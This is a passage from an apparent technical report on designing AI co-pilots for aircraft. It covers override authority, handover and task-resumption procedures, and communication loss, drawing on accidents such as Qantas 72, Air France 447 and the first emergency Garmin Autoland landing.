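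In F-16 tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Even if those tests were independent and representative, they couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 560 fly-ups. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

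These figures come from the system's developer and operator, and they don't include a count of nuisance fly-ups in service. Individual cases are still persuasive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes an allied pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived.

Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS protects unconscious pilots without any action on their part, but that pilots can override it. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* says that on the F-35A, the system prompts the pilot first, takes temporary control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and then returns control.

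An airliner would be a harder case. It climbs less steeply than a fighter, so its system would have to start a climb earlier, when an attentive pilot might still be about to act. Needless interventions would therefore be harder to avoid. A violent manoeuvre could also injure passengers. The FAA has evaluated a NASA-designed system tuned for a general aviation aeroplane, judging it on both protection and needless interventions. For airliners, NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason similar technology couldn't work, but that pilots insist on final authority.

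| Design | Who prevails in a disagreement | If the pilot is unconscious | If the data are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | The machine | Keeps the aircraft inside its limits but doesn't avoid terrain | The pilot can't push through |
| Soft limits | The pilot, by using force | Keeps the aircraft inside its limits but doesn't avoid terrain | The pilot can push through, if there is time |
| Auto GCAS | The pilot, by using the override | Flies the escape manoeuvre | Should switch itself off if it can't verify the data |

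### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Some indicated a very high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, as if the aircraft were close to stalling. It was not, but the flight control computers pushed the nose down, and did so again less than three minutes later. The two dives injured more than 100 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed.

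The computers checked for false data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that when one value suddenly jumped, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A second false spike at the end of that period could get past the check. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340.

A soft limit might not have helped much in this accident, even though the accident is the obvious argument against hard limits. The captain pulled back on the stick at once and reported that this seemed to have no effect at first. Even if the aircraft had responded immediately, a pilot can't react before the dive begins, and the first moments are enough to throw unbelted people against the ceiling. An override is more useful against a lasting fault or a second dive.

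The "do no harm" priority addresses the problem earlier, by stopping the system from acting on data it can't verify. But if protection switches off whenever sensors disagree, the crew loses it when their own instruments may be misleading them. Also, on Flight 72 the software did verify the data, but its method had a gap. An AI co-pilot using the same sensor values would have been no more reliable unless it also compared them with independent data, such as the aircraft's speed, weight and pitch.

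### Must the human always be able to override?

Flight 72 is one reason many pilots want the last word in every situation. The full argument for an override has five premises:

1. The pilot in command is responsible for the outcome of the flight.
2. It is unfair, and unsafe, to hold people responsible for actions they cannot prevent.
3. Every automated system will sometimes act wrongly, because of false data or a situation its designers didn't foresee.
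4. Pilots will recognise some of these cases and do better.
5. The harm they prevent by overriding will exceed the harm they cause by overriding a system that was right.
6. Therefore the pilot must always be able to override the system.

Incapacity is an exception to the fourth premise, since an unconscious pilot recognises nothing. The conclusion still holds, because a system can act when the pilot is incapacitated and still let a capable pilot override it, as Auto GCAS does. Incapacity does rule out a stricter rule that the machine must have permission before it acts.

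Lack of time is a more serious objection. A pilot may be awake, skilled and legally in charge, yet unable to diagnose a problem in time to make effective use of an override. Amy Pritchett, who contributed to the NASA work on function allocation and now heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, made a related complaint at a conference reported by Aerospace America (2026). She said supervisors have to detect subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. In her view, a core failure of most autonomous systems is that they can't detect when they are reaching their limits and alert the crew. An early alert gives the crew time to use its authority.

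One objection to the fifth premise is that the human may act wrongly. A spatially disoriented pilot can be awake and confident while flying towards the ground, and might override an automatic recovery that would have saved the aircraft. A startled pilot might push through a soft limit and stall.

Whether an override makes flying safer overall depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs. Suppose a protective system activates correctly 100 times and pilots wrongly overrule it in 5% of those cases, making five harmful overrides. If the system also activates falsely twice, and pilots could rescue the aircraft 90% of the time, the override would save 1.8 flights on average, so a hard limit with no override would be safer. With six false activations, the override would save 5.4 flights and be the better choice. This calculation treats all these mistakes as equally serious, which they may not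 be.

The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get, partly because successful interventions by pilots attract little attention. Pritchett says technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that crews usually handle them quietly. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots can't resolve it, but that figure excludes the failures they do resolve. Her numbers support the fourth premise, but they don't show how often pilots would be right to overrule a protective system.

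For a narrow protection with a long record of very few false activations, a hard limit can therefore be safer than one the pilot can override. Developers have much more trouble showing that false activations are rare in a learned system. Until they can, the calculation favours letting a conscious pilot overrule an AI co-pilot, with protections like those in Auto GCAS for a pilot who doesn't respond.

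### Authority that can be delegated, and responsibility that can't

The first premise of the argument is already law in the United States. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3) gives the pilot in command responsibility and final authority. According to Aerospace America, Pritchett told the conference that the rule applies however much automation is in use, and even to a remote pilot.

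She says a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and later revoke it, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome." When the captain of the example airliner lets the AI fly an approach, the AI decides each control movement, but the captain remains responsible for the landing.

Traded control fits this distinction well, because the pilot knowingly hands over the controls and can take them back. Under blended control, neither party chose the −1 degree command in the traffic example, but the captain would still be responsible for it. Hard limits fit least well, because the aircraft's designers set them before the flight and the pilot can't override them with the stick. Authorities have nevertheless certified airliners with such limits for decades, so they evidently don't take "final authority" to mean that every control input must take effect.

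Pritchett calls humans poor monitors, citing the 1951 report that contained Fitts's list. She wants a machine to announce what it is doing and why, to ask for help as it nears its limits, and to explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp.

EASA asks for similar behaviour in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which is guidance and not binding law. Four of its objectives affect who has the last word:

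| Objective | What the system should do | In the example airliner |
|---|---|---|
| HF-04 | Ask the user to cross-check a decision when procedures require it | The AI asks the captain to confirm which engine has failed |
| HF-05 | In a complex but normal situation, identify a poor plan, argue for a better one and accept a refusal | The AI proposes a longer route that would lower the workload before landing |
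| HF-07 | Detect poor decision-making in a time-critical situation, alert the user and assist | The AI warns a pilot who is descending too fast near the runway |
| EXP-15 | Provide explanations at a time suited to the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the flight | The AI announces that it is about to lower the landing gear |

None of the four gives the AI authority to impose its own plan. HF-07 comes closest, but it requires an alert and assistance, and leaves the decision to the pilot. EASA also says a decision can be judged only by the information the person had at the time and the goals they had to balance. A captain who lands in a strong crosswind because of smoke in the cabin may be making the best choice available, even though software that monitors only the wind would flag an error.

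The landing gear example comes from EASA's guidance. Lowering the gear affects the aircraft's performance, so the AI should inform the crew before it acts. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come after the action.

This is a problem for HF-07 because its warnings come when there is little time to explain them. A captain who hears "Go around" with no reason has to either trust the AI or lose seconds investigating. EASA's guidance for EXP-13, its objective on the level of detail, offers a possible compromise by calling for concise explanations in urgent situations. "Crosswind 18, limit 15" takes about two seconds to say and gives the captain something to check against the wind display.

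If the captain takes over from the AI after that warning and continues the approach, the decision is within the captain's authority and the captain is responsible for the result. If the AI never gave the warning because its wind sensor had failed, the captain would still be responsible under 14 CFR 91.3, despite having less information to act on.

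## Handing over control and resuming after an interruption

A captain who takes over an approach because the crosswind is too strong may also inherit a checklist the AI has half finished. During a planned handover, whoever is flying continues until the other party is ready, but if the automation suddenly stops and returns control, a pilot must fly at once. Resuming a suspended task depends mostly on memory, because someone has to notice that the task is unfinished, find the right place in it and check that the earlier steps are still valid.

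### What a handover has to convey

US flight instructors teach a three-part exchange for handing over the controls. The first pilot says "You have the flight controls", the other pilot takes hold and replies "I have the flight controls", and the first pilot repeats the original words. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, so someone is always flying.

An AI handing control to a pilot has to convey more than a captain handing control to a first officer. The first officer has usually been watching the same instruments and hearing the same radio calls as the captain, while a pilot taking over from an AI may have been busy with something else.

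| Item | Example on an approach | Possible result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Autothrust stays on and holds 140 knots | The pilot and autothrust work against each other |
| Trim | The aircraft is in trim | The nose moves suddenly when the AI lets go |
| Intentions | Land on runway 27, or climb to 3,000 feet if the landing fails | The pilot follows a different plan |
| Unfinished tasks | The landing checklist stopped at the flaps | Nobody finishes the checklist |

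Trim balances an aircraft so that it holds its attitude without force on the controls. An autopilot can hold the controls against a growing imbalance, such as one caused by ice, without the pilots feeling it. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to counter the whole imbalance.

Reading all four items aloud could take 15 seconds. It would be quicker for the AI to speak only the reason for the handover and anything abnormal, and to display the rest. A planned handover to a pilot could then go like this:

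1. The AI announces the reason and how long it can continue flying.
2. It displays the four items.
3. The pilot takes hold of the stick and says "I have control".
4. The AI checks for both the words and the hand on the stick, lets go and says "You have control". The display now names the pilot who is flying.
5. If nobody answers, the AI keeps flying and calls both pilots. At a height the crew chose beforehand, it breaks off the landing.

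The last step requires testing beyond the limits of the operational design domain. If an AI alerts the crew for help at 15 knots of crosswind, it must still be able to control the aircraft at 18 knots until they respond.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without their usual stall protection.

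| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | The co-pilot in the right seat says he has the controls |
| About 10 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 45 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | Control switches between the co-pilots, and the captain returns from his rest |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

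The right-seat co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. All 228 people aboard died. The false speed readings had lasted about a minute. According to the BEA, the co-pilots recognised that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

The right-seat co-pilot announced within about a second that he had control, but he had no explanation of what had failed or what to do next. The later switch between the co-pilots was less clear. On this Airbus the two sidesticks don't move together, and a button gives one of them priority. The left-seat co-pilot took priority, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

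An AI co-pilot that lost its speed data couldn't safely go on flying as before, but it would still have a record of the pitch and engine thrust that had kept the aircraft level a few seconds earlier. It could display "Airspeed unreliable" with those two values, so a startled pilot could hold them while working out the rest of the problem. If the attitude data were still trustworthy, the AI could also hold that pitch and thrust for a few seconds while alerting the crew to take over, which would give them a short planned handover instead of a sudden return of control.

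Control can also return to the crew without anyone noticing. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, 1998) describes the December 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 whose crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light and didn't notice that someone had accidentally disengaged the autopilot. An AI therefore shouldn't treat pressure on the stick as a complete handover. It may have to yield at once, but it should keep asking who is flying until a pilot answers.

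### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain forgotten tasks with the same mechanisms as other kinds of forgetting. A goal, such as finishing a checklist, has a level of activation in memory, and a person who tries to recall what to do next gets whichever goal is most active at that moment. Activation rises each time the person brings the goal to mind and falls as the goal ages:

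m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has recalled the goal, and T is the time since the goal formed. When T is four times as long, n must be twice as large for the goal to be equally active.

Old goals fade from memory gradually, so they interfere with newer ones. People therefore have to focus on a new goal briefly to make it stand out, but focusing on it for too long makes it harder to displace later. Altmann and Trafton estimated that one to two seconds was about right for people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs.

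A suspended goal is harder to recall because the goals that arose during the interruption are newer. According to the model, to recall it, a person needs a cue that they linked to the goal before turning away and that is still there afterwards. Suppose a controller calls when a captain is about to check the flaps. The flap lever is a poor cue because it looks the same whether or not the checklist is finished. A checklist page that stays open at "Flaps" is a better one. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) has since extended the model to remembering intentions in general and fitted it to data from an earlier experiment.

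### Measuring the resumption lag

Resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first correct action on the interrupted task. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured it in four experiments with 96 students, but they counted the first mouse click whether or not it was correct. The students allocated fuel and munitions to simulated tanks. The computer interrupted them 30 times in an hour, switching them to classifying radar targets for 30 to 45 seconds and then returning them to the tanks.

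After an interruption, people took an average of 3.8 seconds to resume the task, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. At 140 knots, an airliner covers about 140 metres in the extra 1.9 seconds. This delay would seldom matter on a stable approach, so forgetting the task altogether is the greater danger.

The same experiments tested cues by showing an alert two, four, six or eight seconds before each interruption. Half the students could still see their task during this warning period, while the others saw a blank screen. Seeing the task made a statistically reliable difference to resumption time only with eight seconds' warning. Even then, the blank screen seems to have slowed resumption, rather than the visible task speeding it up. This is weak support for cues, and pilots don't get eight seconds' warning before a radio call.

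Dodhia and Dismukes (2008), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, studied whether people resume at all. They suggest three reasons for forgetting:

- The interruption arrives too abruptly for the person to form a clear intention to return.
- New demands follow as soon as it ends.
- Nothing marks the end distinctly.

In the first experiment, students answered 220 questions in 20 blocks. The computer interrupted five of these blocks with a block on another subject. The students knew they should go back to the unfinished block afterwards, but the computer moved on to a new block unless they pressed a key.

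Without help, students often forgot to return to the interrupted task. One group saw a four-second reminder when the interruption began, another saw a blank screen for as long, and a third had a pause of 8 to 12 seconds after each block. A second experiment marked the end of the interruption more clearly. Dodhia and Dismukes report that the results support all three explanations. An AI co-pilot could apply the third explanation by displaying "Landing checklist unfinished" when a radio call ends. It would have more trouble providing a ten-second pause in a busy cockpit.

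### Interrupted pilots in a simulator

The most direct evidence about cockpits comes from *Investigating Interruptions* (Latorella, 1999), in which fourteen airline pilots flew approaches in a NASA simulator resembling a Boeing 737. While they worked through set procedures, a controller interrupted them with instructions to do short, familiar tasks, such as entering a new runway in the flight management computer.

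Pilots made 53% more errors in interrupted procedures, or about one error in every two procedures compared with one in every three without an interruption. They also made an error in about one of every six interrupting tasks. They didn't take longer overall, which suggests they may have hurried to make up the time and become less accurate.

On average, the pilots took just over seven seconds to acknowledge an instruction and another five to begin acting on it. If a pilot took the same 12 seconds to respond to an AI's handover request, an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute would lose 140 feet. This is only a rough guide, because entering a runway is a different task from taking the controls. An average is also too optimistic for design, since the AI has to remain safe when the pilot is much slower.

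Latorella's *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* compares spoken and on-screen instructions. The instructions interrupted pilots who were either listening to a recorded airport information message or looking up the aircraft's status on a display.

| Pilot's task | Interrupting instruction | Errors in the interrupted procedure | Seconds from acknowledging to starting |
|---|---|---|---|
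| Listening | Spoken | 0.96 | 12.0 |
| Listening | On a screen | 0.29 | 23.7 |
| Reading | Spoken | 0.39 | 10.2 |
| Reading | On a screen | 0.21 | 11.0 |

Pilots made by far the most errors when speech interrupted their listening. An AI should therefore avoid talking over a controller to remind the captain about a checklist. A message on the screen caused fewer errors, but pilots who were listening took about twice as long to act on it. That delay is acceptable for a reminder, but an urgent handover has to be spoken even if it drowns out the radio.

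The pilots flew alone, without an outside view and with more interruptions than usual. Some of their errors, such as doing harmless steps in the wrong order, would hardly matter on a real flight. The direction of the main result is convincing, but the error rates are probably higher than a two-pilot crew's would be.

### Checklists on real flights

Interruptions are common in airline flying. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi observed scheduled flights for *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (2001) and found many kinds of events that drew pilots away from their preflight duties. *Checklist interruption and resumption*, a study of 14 crews in a simulator, found that the length of interruptions mattered more than their number.

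Checklists are meant to catch whatever a crew has forgotten, but crews also deviate from checklist procedures. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 flights from the cockpit at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure, however small. He counted 899, of which 194 involved checklists. The crews caught or discussed only 18% of all deviations and 14% of those involving checklists.

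Most of these deviations had no visible consequence, and the error rate per opportunity was probably well below 1%. Two habits accounted for nearly half of the checklist deviations. Pilots responded to an item without looking at it, or they used the checklist as a to-do list instead of completing the items first and then using it to verify them. An AI that reads the items aloud wouldn't cure either habit. Comparing each reply with the aircraft's sensors would help more.

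### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255, an MD-82, crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had failed to use the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, were extended. The take-off warning system didn't alert the crew because it had no electrical power. The board couldn't determine why.

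Dodhia and Dismukes describe repeated interruptions while the crew was taxiing, including a change of runway. These are a plausible reason for the omission, but the board named the unused checklist and the unpowered warning in its probable cause. Altmann and Trafton cite the board's report as an example of losing one's place in a checklist, but the example doesn't fit because the crew didn't use the checklist.

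If an AI co-pilot tracks only tasks that someone has started, it has nothing to resume when the crew never calls for the taxi checklist. It needs a list of the tasks due at each stage of the flight, so it can report an unused checklist before the aircraft enters the runway. It also has to tell the crew when it can't check the flaps, or they could take its silence to mean the flaps are set correctly.

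### How the AI should resume a task

An AI may stop because a pilot pauses or overrides it, or because its computer restarts. After a pause, its memory is intact but may be out of date. After an override, it also has to treat the pilot's action as a deliberate decision and not try to correct it. After a restart, it has only the information it had stored in memory that survives a loss of power.

The same procedure can cover all three:

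1. **Save the state of the task.** While working, the AI keeps a record of the task's purpose, the current step, who assigned it and the instructions behind it.
2. **Mark completed actions.** It records each action as "started" before acting and as "completed" only after a sensor or a pilot confirms the result.
3. **Reread the aircraft's actual state.** On resuming, it checks the switches, flaps, gear, radios and flight path, and trusts them over its own record where they differ, unless the sensors disagree among themselves.
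4. **Discard expired instructions.** A newer clearance replaces an older one, and anything that applied to a previous runway or altitude lapses.
5. **Recheck the preconditions.** The AI confirms that the next step is still safe, that it still has authority to do it, and that the aircraft is inside the operational design domain.
6. **Tell the crew.** It states where the task stopped, what has changed and what it proposes to do next.
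7. **Wait for consent if the step is consequential.** This includes anything that changes the flight path or the aircraft's configuration, or that is hard to undo.

The distinction between "started" and "completed" matters if the power fails during an action. If the record shows that the AI started to lower the flaps but not that it finished, the flap sensor can show whether it did. But if the AI was sending a message to a controller, there may be no sensor on the aircraft that shows whether the controller received it, so the AI has to ask the crew.

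Conventional software should keep this record, even if a language model conducts the conversation, because the models were so inconsistent in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

During a restart, all of the AI's tasks should return to the pilots. The display showing who is doing what must run on a separate computer from the AI, because otherwise it could freeze during the restart and keep showing "AI has the radios". Once the AI is running again, it should offer to take its tasks back and wait for a pilot to agree. If it restarts again soon afterwards, it is safer to leave it off until the crew has time to deal with it.

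### Why repeating an action can do harm

Some commands, such as "set flaps to 20", have the same effect however often the AI sends them, provided that nothing else has changed. Repeating "lower the flaps by one step" can lower them too far. If the computer fails after the flaps have moved from 15 to 20, sending the command again after the restart moves them to 25. Designers can avoid this error by having the AI always command a final setting instead of a relative change.

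A command written as a final setting can still be unsafe to repeat if the situation has changed. Suppose the AI shuts off fuel to the left engine with the captain's approval, and then the AI itself restarts. Meanwhile, the captain finds that the engine is undamaged and starts it again. If the AI resumed its saved checklist and repeated "left engine fuel: off", it would shut down a working engine. The AI therefore has to recheck the preconditions and get consent again, because the captain's earlier approval applied to an engine that had failed.

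### Re-engaging without a jump

When an AI takes back the controls, its first command should match the position the pilot left them in. Suppose the pilot is holding the elevator, the tail surface that moves the nose up or down, at 2 degrees nose up, and the AI calculates that it should be at 1 degree nose down. If the AI applied its value at once, the elevator would jump by 3 degrees.

A common solution is to fade out the difference:

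u(t) = u_AI(t) + (1 − t/T)·(u_pilot − u_AI(0))

Here u is the command sent to the elevator, t is the time since the AI took over, and T is the length of the fade. With T = 5 seconds and a constant AI command, the elevator starts at +2 and reaches +0.5 at 2.5 seconds and −1 at 5 seconds, after which only the AI's command applies.

The fade passes through every value between the two commands, so it has the same weakness as blended control if the pilot and the AI command different manoeuvres. The AI should therefore hold the present flight path when it takes over, and begin any turn or descent as a separate step.

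Accumulated error can cause a second kind of jump. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a persistent one. Suppose the AI's target is 3,000 feet, but a pilot deliberately flies at 3,200 feet for a minute. If the AI keeps adding during that time, it accumulates 200 × 60 = 12,000 foot-seconds of error. If the controller applies 0.0005 degrees of elevator per foot-second, that total would add 6 degrees of nose-down elevator as soon as the AI re-engaged. Designers can prevent this by pausing the sum while a pilot flies and choosing a new starting value when the AI takes over.

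### A landing checklist interrupted by a runway change

The first officer of the example airliner is flying an approach, and the AI is running the landing checklist with the captain. After the fourth of six items, the controller assigns a shorter parallel runway and tells the crew to stay level at 3,000 feet for now. The captain pauses the AI and talks to the controller. The first officer asks for less flap to reduce drag in level flight, and the captain moves the lever from 30 to 20. Ninety seconds later, the captain asks the AI to continue.

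| Item | Saved record | What the AI finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin ready | Completed | No change | Stays completed |
| Altimeters set | Completed | The airport's air pressure is the same | Stays completed |
| Landing gear down | Completed | The sensors show it down and locked | Stays completed, with no new command |
| Flaps 30 | Completed | The flaps are at 20 | Opens again |
| Landing guidance tuned | Started | The radio is set for the old runway | The AI discards the old frequency and proposes the new one |
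| Autobrake 2 | Not started | The new runway is shorter | The AI discards the setting and asks the crew to choose |

The AI says, "The checklist stopped at landing guidance, which is still tuned to the old runway. Flaps are now at 20." It doesn't move the flaps back to 30, because the captain changed them on purpose and the aircraft is still level. When the first officer resumes the descent and calls for flaps 30, the AI can move them and mark the item complete.

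If the AI had continued from the fifth item, it would have missed the flaps. Starting again from the top would have caught them if the captain had looked at the lever. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, some people recommend restarting after every interruption because pilots who fly several legs in a day can confuse an item they have just completed with the same item on an earlier flight. But crews don't always have time to start again, according to the same article.

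The AI's record would prevent that confusion, but its sensors can be wrong, and a second look by a pilot is an independent check. When a checklist has six items and takes perhaps 20 seconds, the crew should start it again whenever there is time. The saved record is more useful on a long checklist, such as the one for an engine failure, where repeating some steps could be dangerous.

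## What the AI does when communication is lost

In the runway-change example, the captain could pause and restart the AI because it recognized both commands. Communication between the captain and the AI can fail, and so can the radio to air traffic control or the data link to a supporting ground station. Each failure leaves different people able to act, so a single "communication lost" mode would not suit every case. People can also mistake one failure for another. When Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency, the tower treated it as having no radio, although its pilots were awake and could still transmit on the emergency frequency.

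### When the crew and the AI misunderstand each other

Noise makes speech recognition less accurate, and stress changes a pilot's voice. An oxygen mask probably makes both problems worse, so a spoken interface is likely to perform worst in an emergency. Three objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper deal with this:

- **HF-21** requires that pilots can switch off natural speech and use other interfaces.
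- **HF-22** requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is working.
- **HF-23** requires it to move between natural speech and fixed phrases, depending on the dialogue, the situation and the task.

The main symptom EASA describes is that the system less often gets an instruction right the first time. Other signs are that a pilot soon repeats a request or corrects an action right after asking for it.

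Suppose the AI counts how many of the last 20 instructions the pilot had to repeat, and switches to fixed phrases when the count reaches four. If the system normally understands 95% of instructions the first time, the chance of four or more repeats in a given set of 20 is 1.6%. If its accuracy falls to 70%, the chance is 89%. But a crew may take half an hour to give 20 instructions, so a single misunderstood command about the flight path should also trigger the switch.

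A fixed phrase names a parameter and its value, so "Standby radio, one two one decimal five" leaves less to interpret than "get me the emergency frequency". But pilots have to remember the wording, which is harder under stress.

EASA's guidance is inconsistent about when fixed phrases help. Under HF-23, the system should switch to them when its performance drops. Under HF-21, they are not an alternative when noise or an altered voice causes the drop. HF-21 is more convincing for those cases, because a microphone that picks up mostly wind noise will garble a short phrase too. Fixed phrases help when the AI recognizes the words but misinterprets them. If it can't make out the words, it should go straight to a screen and buttons.

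Before the system stops using speech, it should announce the change and name the method that will replace speech. It should also confirm that the replacement works and offer a way back to speech when conditions improve. EASA calls merely muting the system "neither sufficient nor acceptable", because the AI may still have information that the crew needs. For example, a muted AI that detects 18 knots of crosswind has to get the pilots' attention some other way.

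While the dialogue is unreliable, the AI can continue the tasks it already has, but it shouldn't treat unclear words as consent to take on a new one. The captain can give consent by pressing a button instead.

### Inferring incapacity from silence

If the screen and buttons work but nobody answers, the pilots may be unconscious. An AI has to infer this from a lack of control inputs, unanswered prompts, or a measured danger such as low cabin pressure.

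Inactivity alone is weak evidence that a pilot is incapacitated, because a healthy pilot in cruise may touch nothing for many minutes. An unanswered prompt is stronger evidence, so the AI prompts the pilot to press a button, repeats the prompt more loudly, and takes over only if the pilot still doesn't respond. According to Twin & Turbine (2023), a magazine for aircraft owners, Autoland can also engage after either of two other protections has activated, one that steers the aircraft away from extreme attitudes and an emergency descent mode.

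Loss of cabin pressure leaves little time for prompts. At 25,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to *Autoland in Practice*, a blog post from the British ground school BGS. If the system waited ten minutes before its first prompt, the pilot would no longer be able to reply. The system therefore has to start a descent in response to the pressure loss, without waiting for the pilot to stop responding.

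Everyone aboard can die if a pilot's incapacity goes undetected. In October 1999, the pilots of a Learjet 35 failed to answer controllers for nearly four hours before the aircraft crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this accident directly inspired Autoland. Investigators concluded that the cabin had lost pressure, but couldn't determine why the crew didn't get enough oxygen. In a more recent case, the NTSB (2025), the US accident investigator, found that a condition affecting everyone aboard, such as lost cabin pressure, had likely incapacitated them all.

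If the captain of the example airliner stops responding, the AI should alert the first officer, who can check on the captain and decide what to do. But as these accidents show, one loss of pressure can disable both pilots at once, so the AI also needs a plan for when neither pilot responds.

A false detection takes the controls from a pilot who is managing an emergency. As with detecting overload, false alarms will probably outnumber real cases. If pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours and a detector activates falsely once in 100,000, it will be wrong ten times for every time it is right. That rate may still be acceptable because a missed case is much worse, but only if a conscious pilot can easily cancel the takeover and keep communicating during it.

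### Autoland's first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on their oxygen masks, according to a statement by its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* explains that after a loss of pressure, Garmin's system descends to 15,000 feet and starts Autoland if the pilots don't intervene. On this flight, the aircraft was level at 18,000 feet over high terrain, according to tracking data.

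The pilots could have cancelled Autoland, but they left it on and monitored it. The operator said they did this because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. It also said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. On the tower frequency, a synthetic voice gave part of the aircraft's call sign, its position and the words "pilot incapacitation", and announced an emergency landing on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, puts that call at about 2:11 p.m., while the FAA put the landing at around 2:20. Those times are only about nine minutes apart, so either the announced 19 minutes or the reconstructed times are well off.

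The system also broadcast on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. Another pilot in the area told AIN that he heard a man on that frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots says that they can communicate only on 121.5. Somebody else on the radio adds that they would have to cancel Autoland to change the frequency.

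No human voice came from the aircraft on the tower frequency. The controller told other pilots that the King Air had no radio. About a minute before it landed, the controller cleared it to use any runway "if you can hear me". The King Air stopped on the runway, and Autoland shut down the engines. Nobody needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

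The official statements from those first days contain no findings. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system had been activated. The FAA was investigating, and the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria, according to AvBrief. The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but the masked voice on 121.5 MHz supports its account of a pressure loss.

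The phrase "pilot incapacitation" in the message was a built-in assumption. Garmin and the FAA had based the certification safety case on a crew that couldn't fly. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company designed Autoland to work if the pilots could do nothing. It had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want, such as control of the radio. The flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacity, though the FAA says a partly incapacitated pilot may also use it. The supplement doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around, which a pilot monitoring the landing would want to know.

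In *He Says, She Says*, Joe and Deanna Casey, who train pilots on aircraft like this, disagree about the crew's choice to leave Autoland in control. Joe Casey has run thousands of exercises in sudden pressure loss, and in his experience the pilots who cope best fly the aircraft by hand first. He thinks this flight would probably have ended safely without Autoland. Deanna Casey defends the crew's decision, but she would probably have taken over, because that would have let the crew pick the airport and talk to controllers.

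Some of this disagreement comes from the design. The pilots had to choose between letting the automation fly the aircraft and using their own radio normally. An AI co-pilot could offer a button for a pilot to press to confirm they are awake. The AI would then keep flying, give the pilot the radio back and change its broadcast to "pilots responding, automation flying". Controllers would then know whether anyone aboard could answer them.

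### When the radio to air traffic control fails

Lost radio contact often has an ordinary cause, such as a wrongly tuned frequency. The crew, or the AI if it has the radios, should try the previous frequency, the other radio, 121.5 MHz and any data link to the controller. If none works, the crew sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on a controller's display, to 7600, the code for radio failure.

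The crew then follows rules that let a controller predict the flight without talking to it. In the United States, these are in 14 CFR 91.185, which applies to flights under instrument flight rules. A crew that can fly by sight stays in those conditions and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the rule covers three things:

1. **Route.** The crew flies the route in the last clearance. If the controller had been steering the aircraft by headings, the crew goes directly to the point or route that those headings were leading to. Without an assigned route, the crew uses the one the controller said to expect, and failing that, the one in the flight plan.
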